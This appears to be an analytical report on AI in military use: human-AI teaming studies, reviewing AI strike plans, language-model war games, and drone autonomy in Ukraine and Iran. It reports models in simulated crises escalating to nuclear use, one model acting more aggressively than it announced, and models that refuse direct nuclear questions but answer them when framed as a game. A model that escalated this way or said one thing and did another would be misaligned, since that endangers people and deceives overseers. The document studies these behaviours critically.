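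A person won again in January 2026. The South Korean pilot MinChan Kim narrowly beat an AI drone in a best-of-nine final, although the drone's team had set the fastest lap of the championship, 12.032 seconds (ITWeb, *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight*, 2026). The drone made a mistake in the deciding race, and Kim took advantage of it (Dajani, *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, 2026).

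The fastest pilot may not be the most reliable, but reliability matters less for cheap attack drones than for racing drones. If each drone has a 60 percent chance of reaching its target, sending two gives an 84 percent chance that at least one arrives, provided their failures are independent. An army can accept a 40 percent failure rate for a drone that costs a few thousand dollars, but not for a crewed aircraft.

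Drone racing is also a narrow test of flying. The gates don't move, nobody jams the camera, and pilots never have to tell a military target from a civilian vehicle. The races are good evidence that machines can control an aircraft at high speed, but almost no evidence that they can choose a target.

People and machines are harder to compare as fighter pilots. In a 2020 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, software from the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot five to nil in a simulator, but the software always knew exactly where its opponent was. In 2023, AI flew a modified F-16, with safety pilots aboard, in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. DARPA did not reveal who won. In 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing let AI fly a Gripen fighter in simulated long-range combat against another real aircraft. The AI manoeuvred the Gripen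 and told its pilot when to fire.

Pilots may not accept such help. The War Zone reports that in earlier DARPA tests, at least one pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could do anything, because he was convinced it would endanger him.

### People who follow bad advice

That pilot trusted the machine too little, but the more common worry is automation bias. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns that it could lead to accidents or unintended conflict.

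*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for automation bias among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received advice from what they believed was an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right, and whether to describe its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

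People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answer on the software's advice. Their estimated chance of doing so peaked at 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for people with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

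However, changing an answer isn't always a mistake, because half the advice was right. Participants averaged only 53 percent in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing between two options. Someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to a system that has supposedly been tested extensively. The curve is therefore better evidence of who relies on AI than of who relies on it too much.

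Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguished between following good advice and following bad advice. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9.0 percent. When the AI's advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians, after adjusting for skill in the practice rounds, trust in AI and several other differences.

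Cadets also considered how well a source had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when told that it had been tested extensively, and in 4.6 percent when told that testing was still under way. The civilians reacted about equally to both. Armed forces want people to respond to testing as the cadets did, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that training may explain why they did. But the cadets took the test in 2025 and the civilians in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were also all American, and nobody in either group was making a decision that could kill someone.

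Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure, which would make distrust a far bigger problem than automation bias, is probably misleading. The cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds and got AI advice in about 44 percent of them, or roughly 519, and the analysis covers 516 trials. It therefore seems to include nearly every round with AI advice, even those in which a cadet's first answer was right and the software agreed, so that keeping the answer didn't show distrust.

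Distrusting a machine can still lead to deaths. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Kahn and colleagues cite this as a case in which the ship's combat system had the right information but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected it.

More reliable software may make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more errors of this kind with software that is always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varies. A reviewer who has approved 500 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to check the next one carefully.

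### What officers and the public will accept

Surveys suggest that military personnel are fairly cautious about AI. According to Kahn and colleagues, earlier studies found that some military respondents trust AI in theory but hold conservative views on how to use and oversee it. Cadets in their own survey were more enthusiastic about AI's benefits than civilians, but also more worried about its dangers and less likely to think it was more accurate than people. In *AI, trust, and the war room* (2025), Paul Lushenko asked American officers to compare hypothetical AI systems whose features he varied at random. Their trust depended on a combination of features, including how well a system performed and what oversight it had.

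Such answers may not predict what officers would do in a war, when refusing to use a fast system could lead to deaths on their own side. Public opinion seems to shift under that kind of pressure. In two survey experiments in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Horowitz found that Americans became significantly more supportive of developing autonomous weapons if other countries or armed groups might develop them, and much more willing to use such weapons if this would protect American troops.

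Darrell West found a similar shift in a 2018 survey for the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. When he asked American internet users whether their country should develop AI for warfare, 30 percent said yes and 39 percent said no. When he added to the question that adversaries were already doing so, 45 percent said yes and 25 percent said no.

A government that wants these weapons can therefore gain support by pointing to a rival's programme, and the rival's government can then cite the first government's programme in the same way. This is a political version of the security dilemma, but the evidence for it comes from two surveys of Americans, and China's leaders depend much less on public approval. The surveys are also several years old, and opinions may have changed since people saw drones used in Ukraine.

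### Whether mixed teams beat their better half

The DASH experiments can't confirm that people and machines will work best together, as armed forces often say. The published figures compare people with software and include no separate score for plans that software drafted and people then corrected. One DASH 3 participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the software's plans "80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point. That is encouraging, but the figures don't show whether her corrections made the best tool's plans better or worse.

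Research outside the armed forces suggests that teams of people and AI could do either better or worse than the stronger of the two working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments. Mixed teams did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. In identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81 percent of the time, AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent.

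The pattern makes sense if the person has the final say. People who are better than the software at a task can usually tell when its advice is worth taking, while people who are worse will often overrule it when it is right. Teams also tended to lose accuracy when choosing between options and to gain when creating something, such as a text. Mixed teams may therefore be better suited to writing plans than to approving targets.

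Experts using software can also do worse than the software alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) tested 50 doctors on difficult cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those who couldn't scored 74, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Many of the doctors had little practice with the software, so training might have narrowed the gap. Both studies used models that are now far out of date. As software improves, it will outperform people at more tasks, and giving a person the final say will raise accuracy in fewer tasks.

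### When a human check helps

In these experiments, machines did best when the goal was clear and all the relevant facts were available in a form they could use. It mattered less whether the problem was familiar. DASH 3 presented unusual problems, and the best software handled them better than human planners did because it kept the whole briefing in memory. People can still help when an important fact is missing from the data, as the clouds were in DASH 2. They may also be better at deciding whether an attack is worth its risks, but none of these experiments tested that.

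Suppose that software produces 60 plans an hour, of which six are flawed. A reviewer needs three minutes to check a plan properly, because finding a missing fact takes time, so they can check 20 an hour. A proper check catches 90 percent of flawed plans. If the reviewer instead spends one minute on every plan, they catch only 20 percent. Either way, they wrongly reject 5 percent of good plans. The table gives the average result of an hour's work.

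| What the reviewer does | Flawed plans approved | Good plans lost |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything unread | 6.0 | 0 |
| Glances at all 60 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| Checks 20 at random and approves the rest | 4.2 | 0.9 |
| Checks the 20 riskiest and approves the rest | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Checks 20 at random and holds back the rest | 0.2 | 36.9 |

Glancing at every plan satisfies a rule that requires a human in the loop, because a person has approved each one. But it stops fewer flawed plans than properly checking a third of all plans, and it rejects more than two good plans for each flawed one it stops. It is still better than no review if a flawed plan would kill civilians, but not if a flawed plan would only waste a cheap drone.

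The fourth row assumes that the software can pick out 20 plans that include five of the six flawed ones. This makes review far more effective, but only for errors that the software has some way of detecting. A tool that doesn't take weather into account won't flag a plan because of cloud. A reviewer can catch that error with a separate source of information, such as a forecast, but probably not from the software's summary alone.

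Holding back unchecked plans is the only option in the table that stops nearly all the errors, but it loses two-thirds of the software's speed. A commander who expects the enemy to approve every plan unread will find that hard to accept. Three reviewers could check all 60 plans properly, but the force would then need more trained staff, which is one of the things autonomy was supposed to avoid.

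## War games played by people and by language models

The Air Force's planning experiments assumed that the decision to attack had already been made. In war games, the players decide whether to attack. They act as leaders or commanders in an invented crisis, choose what to do each turn, and see how the other side responds. Games between people suggest several ways autonomous weapons could turn a crisis into a war. Language models have often escalated readily in their own games, but how far they go depends heavily on the rules, the time limit and the wording of their instructions.

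### What a game can show

No two states have ever fought a nuclear war, so nobody can observe how leaders behave in one. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) describes war games as a way to study human judgment when there are no real cases to observe. How players reach a decision can matter as much as what they decide. A game might show which intelligence reports a team ignores, or whether arguing as a group makes players more aggressive. It can also produce events that its designers didn't foresee, since, as the economist Thomas Schelling observed after running war games at RAND, even very intelligent people can't list the things that haven't occurred to them.

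A game can't show how likely those events are. If six out of ten games end in war, that doesn't mean a real crisis has a 60 percent chance of war, because the designers picked a crisis that was hard to settle and the players knew nobody would die. Two analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, add in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) that games give players an unrealistically strong bias towards action.

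Comparisons between games are more reliable if only one thing changes. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes crisis games that the think tank ran as a randomised trial in early 2023. The players had at least ten years' experience in national security, and their information about a rival's use of AI varied. If teams with different information behave differently in such a trial, the information is probably the reason, even if all the teams are more warlike than a real government.

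### Where to put the people

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a war game set in a future where China dominates its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance against it. Every side has autonomous systems. The designers wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed could lead to escalation at machine speed, and in this game they did. Yuna Wong, who led the study, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the machines escalated in ways people "didn't expect and couldn't manage". She recalls that the game changed because the simulated fighting killed people. Her team had wondered whether robots might destroy only each other, without anyone caring much.

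RAND concluded that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones. A likely reason is that sinking a crewed ship kills sailors, which their government can hardly ignore, whereas it can choose not to respond to the loss of a drone. A state that replaces crews with machines may therefore save lives in a small clash but make such clashes more likely. RAND also found that replacing crews may not look like a weaker commitment to defend an ally, so the effect on allies and enemies could differ.

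Players changed the autonomy settings of their systems to signal resolve. A commander who lets machines return fire without approval tells the enemy that a hesitant leader won't hold the machines back. Outside a game, this signal works only if the enemy believes it, and it makes backing down harder. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. If an enemy ship turns away as a concession, software might classify the turn as a move to a better firing position.

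This was a single exploratory game, so it is evidence that speed can cause unintended escalation, but not that it usually will. CNAS and Stanford's Hoover Institution later ran a game to look for ways to reduce the danger. Breaking Defense reports that its expert players thought the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules for drones and uncrewed vessels near China, even if China rejected or broke them. A state that holds back alone in a race to build AI can lose a lot. It gives up much less by following a rule that helps drones avoid collisions, and the rule protects the side that follows it, so the rival's agreement may not be necessary.

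### Rehearsing an AGI crisis

RAND's more recent exercises are about advanced AI itself. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025) explains that each one presents an urgent crisis that is also a sign of where AI is heading, and that a facilitator acting as national security adviser leads the discussion. Richard Girven, one of the researchers involved, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios within about a year, totalling more than 1,400 player-hours. At two hours per run, that is about 13 players each time. RAND has since run hundreds.

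Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times. The players form a committee of the US National Security Council and must recommend a response to a cyberattack of unknown origin. The choice is difficult because threats might stop a foreign government but would not stop an AI acting on its own. Retaliating against the wrong country could start a war while the real source kept running. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, held ten exercises in which 119 officials, analysts and other experts faced a pandemic after the accidental release of a virus designed with AI.

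These exercises can reveal gaps in a government's plans, such as a missing authority to shut down a data centre. They provide less evidence about competition between states, because the players all advise the same government, whereas the 2020 game had opposing players who could surprise each other. They also can't test whether the disaster is plausible, because the two-hour meeting starts after it has happened.

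### Three language models as rival leaders

Replacing human players with calculation is an old idea. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes a split at RAND in the 1950s between analysts who treated deterrence as a problem in game theory and economics and social scientists who wanted to study it through human politics, and the quantitative approach won. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) cites work reporting that early American attempts to replace human players with computer models made play more "rational" but also led to more use of nuclear weapons in the games.

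Language models revived the idea of machines playing war games because they can read a scenario and explain their choices. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early test that put five models through a simulated 14-day crisis with 27 possible actions. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reports that all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. The worst was the only one trained without human feedback, a method that rewards the answers people prefer.

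In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate tournament with Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. One had about 1,900 warheads, and the other had about 350 but a much larger army.

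On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 actions, which Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. The models saw only descriptions of the actions, not their scores. Full-scale conventional war scored 100, nuclear signalling began at 125, and a limited nuclear strike scored 450. An action scored at 125 or more had a 5 to 15 percent chance of being pushed up one to three steps by accident, and only the side that took the action knew it was an accident.

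The table gives each model's wins against the other two, and how often it reached three levels of escalation, including in games against itself.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Reached 450 | Reached 850 | Reached 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

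Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low. At the nuclear level, most of its actions went further than it had announced. It often threatened the enemy's cities but never attacked them. Gemini did what it had announced only half the time. It was the only model to choose all-out nuclear war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a game in which its instructions warned of an imminent enemy strike. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline, and its rivals learned to exploit this. It reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice.

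After nuclear signalling or anything stronger, the other side de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their original positions.

### What the 95 percent measures

Accounts of Payne's tournament differ on whether 95 percent of the games featured nuclear signalling, threats or use. The paper gives 95 percent as the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, meaning a score of at least 125, and also as the share with "tactical nuclear use", meaning that at least one side reached 450. Both come to 20 of the 21 games. The exception for nuclear use was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself, in which neither side went beyond 125 in 40 turns.

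The figure for nuclear use may be somewhat too high because it counts every score above 450, including 850 and 950, which stand for threats against cities rather than attacks. Payne mentions three cases in which a side made such a threat when nobody had used a nuclear weapon. His totals also seem to include accidents, since they count both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars.

A single qualifying move is enough for a game to count. Based on the counts in Payne's appendix, at most about one in nine of the two sides' 658 moves scored 450 or more. The models treated limited nuclear strikes as an acceptable option but usually chose something less extreme.

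### What deadlines changed

GPT-5.2's behaviour depended most on whether the game had a deadline. Its typical peak score was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one, and it reached at least 450 in every game with a deadline. In one game over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn. It reasoned that the alternative to using nuclear weapons was "certain strategic defeat", launched a limited strike and won. Payne suggests that training had made it reluctant but not unwilling to escalate, although he can't confirm this without access to the training data.

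The contrast is probably not just luck. If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its 12 games against other models, it would have lost all four games without a deadline only about 3 percent of the time. But the deadline may not be the cause, because the games with deadlines also had different stories. One involved the threat of an imminent nuclear attack and another the threat of the regime's destruction, while the games without deadlines were about alliances and shifts in power. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

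A deadline in a game also differs from one in a real crisis. The game stops when time runs out, so nobody can retaliate for a strike on the last turn, whereas a president who used a nuclear weapon to meet a real deadline would still have to deal with the consequences. This weakens the result as evidence that a real deadline would have the same effect. It is better evidence that testing a model in one setting can miss dangerous behaviour in another.

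### People and models in the same crisis

Lamparth and colleagues gave the same war game to 214 national security experts in 48 teams and to simulated teams run by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In the scenario, many small Chinese militia boats confront an American aircraft carrier group near Taiwan. The teams first recommended rules for a new AI weapon. After the weapon misfired and killed Chinese crew members, they planned a response to China's reaction.

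GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose ten and GPT-4o nine. The models were sometimes more cautious than the experts, as all three were more likely to hold fire unless fired upon. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon pick targets, and all three models favoured a surge in weapons production after the misfire. Payne says the study found models "significantly more aggressive" than people, but Lamparth and colleagues say only that they can be.

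The simulated teams were poor imitations of human ones. Their members agreed with each other too readily, and describing them all as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalation. This may be because the president had ranked protecting American lives first.

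The human results are also worrying, because the officials and academics did not clearly become more cautious about the AI weapon when they had reason to think it would fail. Neither the weapon's accuracy nor its crew's training had a detectable effect on their recommendations, though with only 48 teams the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

Language models can also be more cautious than people. In *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024), a study from George Mason University's National Security Institute, a human security council acted aggressively early in a Taiwan crisis, while an AI council was more measured. China backed down when it faced the human council and invaded when it faced the AI council. One comparison can't establish that toughness prevents wars, but it shows that a less aggressive adviser isn't always safer.

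### Restraint or acceleration

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 short scenarios, most based on dilemmas like those in the game theory of races. In one, a defence minister must either accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or deploy them quickly, without knowing what the rival will do. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits, while Grok 4.1 Fast chose to deploy quickly. On average, the models failed to choose the action that was best for both sides together in 39 percent of cases. The table shows how often selected models chose it in two kinds of game.

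| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% |

Some failures serve a government's interests, as when a model recommends accelerating in a prisoner's dilemma, which helps its own side at the other's expense. Gemini 3 Flash usually chose to accelerate in prisoner's dilemmas but chose restraint in most stag hunts. Grok and DeepSeek mostly chose the harmful action even in stag hunts, so two such advisers could lead their governments into a race that neither wanted.

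Differences between the models create another problem. If one government in a prisoner's dilemma follows Claude Opus 4.5 and its rival follows Grok, the first will almost always hold back while the second races, which is the worst outcome for the first. A government that expects this has a reason to choose the less restrained model. Adding devices such as a mediator to the game helped more than relying on the models' restraint, improving outcomes by up to 31 percent.

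GPT-5.1 wrote the scenarios, which state what each side would gain or lose, whereas real ministers have to guess. The test can therefore show how a model acts when it is told the payoffs, but not whether it would identify a trust dilemma from contradictory reports.

### Whether the rules cause the escalation

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. The score counted territory and military strength but not civilian deaths. His instructions also encouraged escalation. He wrote in one scenario that success required "decisive nuclear action", and warned in another that backing down would make allies defect. These rules and instructions make it less surprising that no model ever made a concession.

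League and Dawson found some support for this objection in three versions of a border crisis between two nuclear states. When the models set their own aims, they avoided war, although they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. They avoided war again when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When that side instead had the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their game also let models describe any action they liked, whereas Payne's models picked from a list, so they can't tell which difference from his tournament mattered.

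Panda and Reddie blame the training texts. Published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. Their private doubts rarely appear in the texts that models are trained on. League and Dawson saw a related problem in games about the Napoleonic Wars. France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever else had happened, and the model seemed to be repeating history instead of responding to the game.

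The rules can't fully explain the models' behavior, since GPT-5.2 and Claude acted very differently under the same ones. The models' own tendencies aren't fixed either. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites a study in which rewording the prompt, or just running it again, changed what models decided in a crisis. Repeating a game many times reveals this variation but doesn't correct a bias present in every run. League and Dawson compare repeating a biased game to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale.

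*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but that all nine models in the study engaged with the same decision when it was a move in an academic game. This difference weakens any claim that the games predict what a model would do with real weapons. Refusals also offer little protection, because military staff often work on hypothetical plans and exercises, and a model can't easily tell which of them someone will later carry out.

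### Models as advisers

Payne accepts that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. He answers the objection that such games are artificial by saying that armed forces already use AI for intelligence analysis and decision support, and may come to rely on it to choose targets and judge how far a crisis has escalated. The Pentagon's order to give commercial models to three million staff makes this more than a theoretical concern. League and Dawson also expect people and AI to make future decisions together, so they want war games to include both.

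The reply justifies studying the models, but not treating their moves as forecasts. In Payne's tournament and in GT-HarmBench, the models made decisions without human review. An official might reject a reckless recommendation, as the West Point cadets usually rejected wrong advice about aircraft, but it's harder to notice what a model leaves out. If a staff officer asks for five ways to respond to a blockade and the software lists five degrees of pressure, compromise could drop out of the discussion even if nobody follows bad advice.

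An armed force could test for this by giving a model the same crisis with different goals, deadlines and wording, and checking whether concessions ever appear among its options. The results would go out of date quickly. When Cobben and colleagues repeated part of their test to see how stable the scores were, providers had already withdrawn two of the 15 models.

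## Autonomy and human control in recent wars

Armed forces have already used AI in real wars, where outsiders can see much less than in a war game. In Ukraine, small computers steer drones onto their targets after jamming cuts off the pilot. In Gaza and Iran, software helped officers draw up long lists of targets. As far as outsiders can tell, people still chose or approved most targets. But approval sometimes took only seconds, and the officers who approved a strike on an Iranian school relied on the same outdated record as their software.

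### How a drone finishes an attack without its pilot

The most common strike drone in Ukraine is the small first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers using live video from its camera. A jammer drowns out the radio link between pilot and drone with noise, and tends to work best at the end of the flight, when the drone is close to the jammer and far from its pilot. Terminal guidance is software that takes over the steering for this last stretch.

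A pilot flies the drone towards the front and marks a truck on the screen. The drone's computer then locates the same truck in each new frame of video. If the link fails, the computer keeps steering so that the truck stays in the centre of the picture until the drone hits it. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a Ukrainian drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, whose computer takes control for the last 500 metres, which takes 18 seconds at 100 kilometres per hour. Because a person chose the truck, this drone would be classed as semi-autonomous under the American directive, but nobody can call it off in those 18 seconds, even if a bus pulls up beside the truck.

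Drones that fly hundreds of kilometres also have to navigate without satellite signals, which Russia jams or fakes. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) gives the Ukrainian defence ministry's account of how they do it. The drone's cameras scan roads, rivers and hills, and its computer compares the footage with stored satellite images to work out where it is. Near the target, the drone switches from manual to autonomous control, and software searches the video for military equipment.

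That search can shift the choice of target from the pilot to the software. Software that follows a truck the pilot has marked leaves that choice with the pilot, but software that attacks whatever resembles a military truck selects the target itself. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes the Lupynis, told NPR that such software can navigate, choose a target or fly towards one.

### Hit rates and numbers

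Most figures on hit rates come from officials and manufacturers. In 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that most FPV units hit their targets 30 to 50 percent of the time, and new pilots as little as 10 percent, mainly because of jamming. He predicted that AI would raise the rate to about 80 percent, according to the version of the Reuters story in The Christian Science Monitor. In March 2025, Breaking Defense reported that drones with AI guidance were three or four times as likely to hit their targets as remotely controlled ones.

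The two estimates agree only for some pilots. A 30 percent hit rate cannot quadruple, so a fourfold gain is possible only if the old rate was 25 percent or lower, as it might be for new pilots or under heavy jamming. Terminal guidance therefore seems to help weak pilots most, which fits the argument that autonomy lets an army expand faster than it can train people. Nobody seems to have published a fair test, in which the same pilots fly with and without the software against similar targets.

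Pilots' accounts are mixed. One told Reuters that he could not have hit what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away without AI guidance (Reuters, *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, 2025). Another, whose unit had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw" and worked poorly against vehicles moving over rough ground. He expected more use of drones controlled by fibre-optic cable. Azhnyuk told NPR that far greater capabilities can make a force "10,000 times more effective". That figure can't refer to accuracy, because a drone that hits 10 percent of the time can become at most ten times more accurate.

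Ukraine could make nearly five million drones in 2025, according to Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace. Breaking Defense reported that only about 10,000 earlier drones, or 0.5 percent of purchases, had AI guidance. It cited an estimate by the analyst Kateryna Bondar that the Ukrainian military wanted to raise this share to at least half in 2025, or about a million drones. By the outlet's own figures, making half of a fleet of two million drones three or four times as likely to hit would let the whole fleet hit 2 to 2.5 times as many targets, much less than the twelvefold increase in killing power the outlet expected.

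AI guidance has spread since then. Trench Art dates its wide use to 2025 for short-range drones and 2026 for medium-range ones. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, cites a defence source who said that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets, American-made attack drones with a range of over 200 kilometres, in about three months over the summer. Most of those strikes used AI guidance and targeting. The total for this one model matches the number that Breaking Defense had given 18 months earlier for all AI-guided drones.

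Ground robots face more obstacles and rely more on human operators. In October 2026, a Ukrainian regiment reported that a supply robot had driven 93 percent of a 20-kilometre route on its own, with an operator driving the other 1.4 kilometres (Censor.NET's *93% of route without operator*). Another robot had to scan the route with lasers first, and the operator still monitored the journey. The battalion's commander wants one person to manage several robots. Vision of Humanity reports that Ukraine captured an enemy position using only uncrewed machines. This kept soldiers out of danger, but it is not evidence that the machines had any autonomy, because people can drive them by remote control.

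### Machines that choose their own targets

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* finds that AI in Ukraine mostly performs single functions, such as recognising a target or flying the last stretch towards it. The systems typically don't find, select and attack a target entirely by themselves.

Some drones on both sides can reportedly attack without an operator. Ukraine's Saker Scout can recognise 64 kinds of Russian equipment and attack after losing its radio link, according to Vision of Humanity. The same article describes Russia's V2U, an attack drone that identifies targets with an American Nvidia chip and has no link to an operator once airborne. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route, circled together and attacked vehicles and civilians. Russia is also building Lancet drones that can circle and pick targets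 autonomously, according to American officials cited in The Indian Express.

The V2U is the weapon most likely to have killed people without anyone choosing the target, but the evidence is weak. Investigators can tell from wreckage that a drone had a chip and no radio, but they can't easily tell whether the seven drones improvised their holding pattern or followed a programmed one. Ukraine also has a reason to portray Russian weapons as indiscriminate.

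The word "autonomous" causes confusion here too. Rozouvan quotes a Russian security source who told the state news agency Tass that most Ukrainian drones fly autonomously along pre-programmed routes. A drone that flies to fixed coordinates needs no AI and does not select its target. Other cases fall in between. Martyshchenko's report for Radio Svoboda quotes someone who praises software that, from a kilometre away, spots a target the pilot may not have seen and draws a square around it. A pilot who approves that target makes the decision, but only about something the software picked out.

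Camouflage still limits how much forces can leave to software. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of all targets because the rest are hidden. His claim is more credible than most from the industry because it makes his own kind of product look worse.

### A year of measure and countermeasure

Russia's long-range Shahed-type drones, a propeller-driven Iranian design, show how long an advantage lasts. Ukraine first shot at them with heavy machine guns and missiles and tried to jam them. In August 2025 it began using interceptor drones flown by human pilots, and from November some had AI guidance for the final approach. By June 2026, AI-assisted interceptors had made dozens of strikes, according to Maria Varenikova's New York Times report, carried by JL (2026). An error poses fairly little danger to civilians because the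 target is another drone.

Russia, however, was introducing a faster drone that would be harder for interceptors to catch. VietNamNet's *Nga tích hợp machine visio trên UAV Geran* describes the jet-powered Geran-4, which cruises at 300 to 350 kilometres per hour, more than twice as fast as the older Geran-2. By Ukrainian counts, Russia launched a few hundred jet drones in June 2026 and nearly 3,000 in August. A Ukrainian air force colonel then warned that Russia was fitting the Geran-4 with machine vision so that it could lock onto a target in the last seconds, even under jamming. In late September, a single jet drone hit a locomotive in the Odesa region.

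Ukraine's new interceptors had about a year before they faced large numbers of much faster drones. Ukraine put terminal guidance on large numbers of short-range drones in 2025, and by autumn 2026 Russia was introducing it on long-range drones. Russia may have wanted faster drones even without the interceptors, though they cost more and are less agile. Ukraine's next countermeasure is an automatic gun turret that also uses machine vision. CNAS found in 2024 that commercial drone technology had given neither side a decisive advantage, and the same seems to be true of AI guidance.

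### From satellite image to strike plan

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American officers chose many of their targets with the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system from the data company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* and Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) describe how it works.

Maven first combines satellite images, drone video, radar signals and intercepted messages on one map. At US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, it drew on 179 sources of data in 2024. Image-recognition software marks a possible target with a yellow box, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. Maven then ranks the aircraft or missiles that could attack the target, based on distance, fuel and time to strike. An officer picks one and can order the strike from the same screen. Afterwards the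 system processes damage reports and produces a new list.

Anthropic's Claude helped US military staff search documents and compare plans. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites press reports that the system that included Claude suggested hundreds of targets, recommended weapons based partly on how many were in stock, and used automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. If lawyers start from that assessment, their review is a less independent human check than it appears to be.

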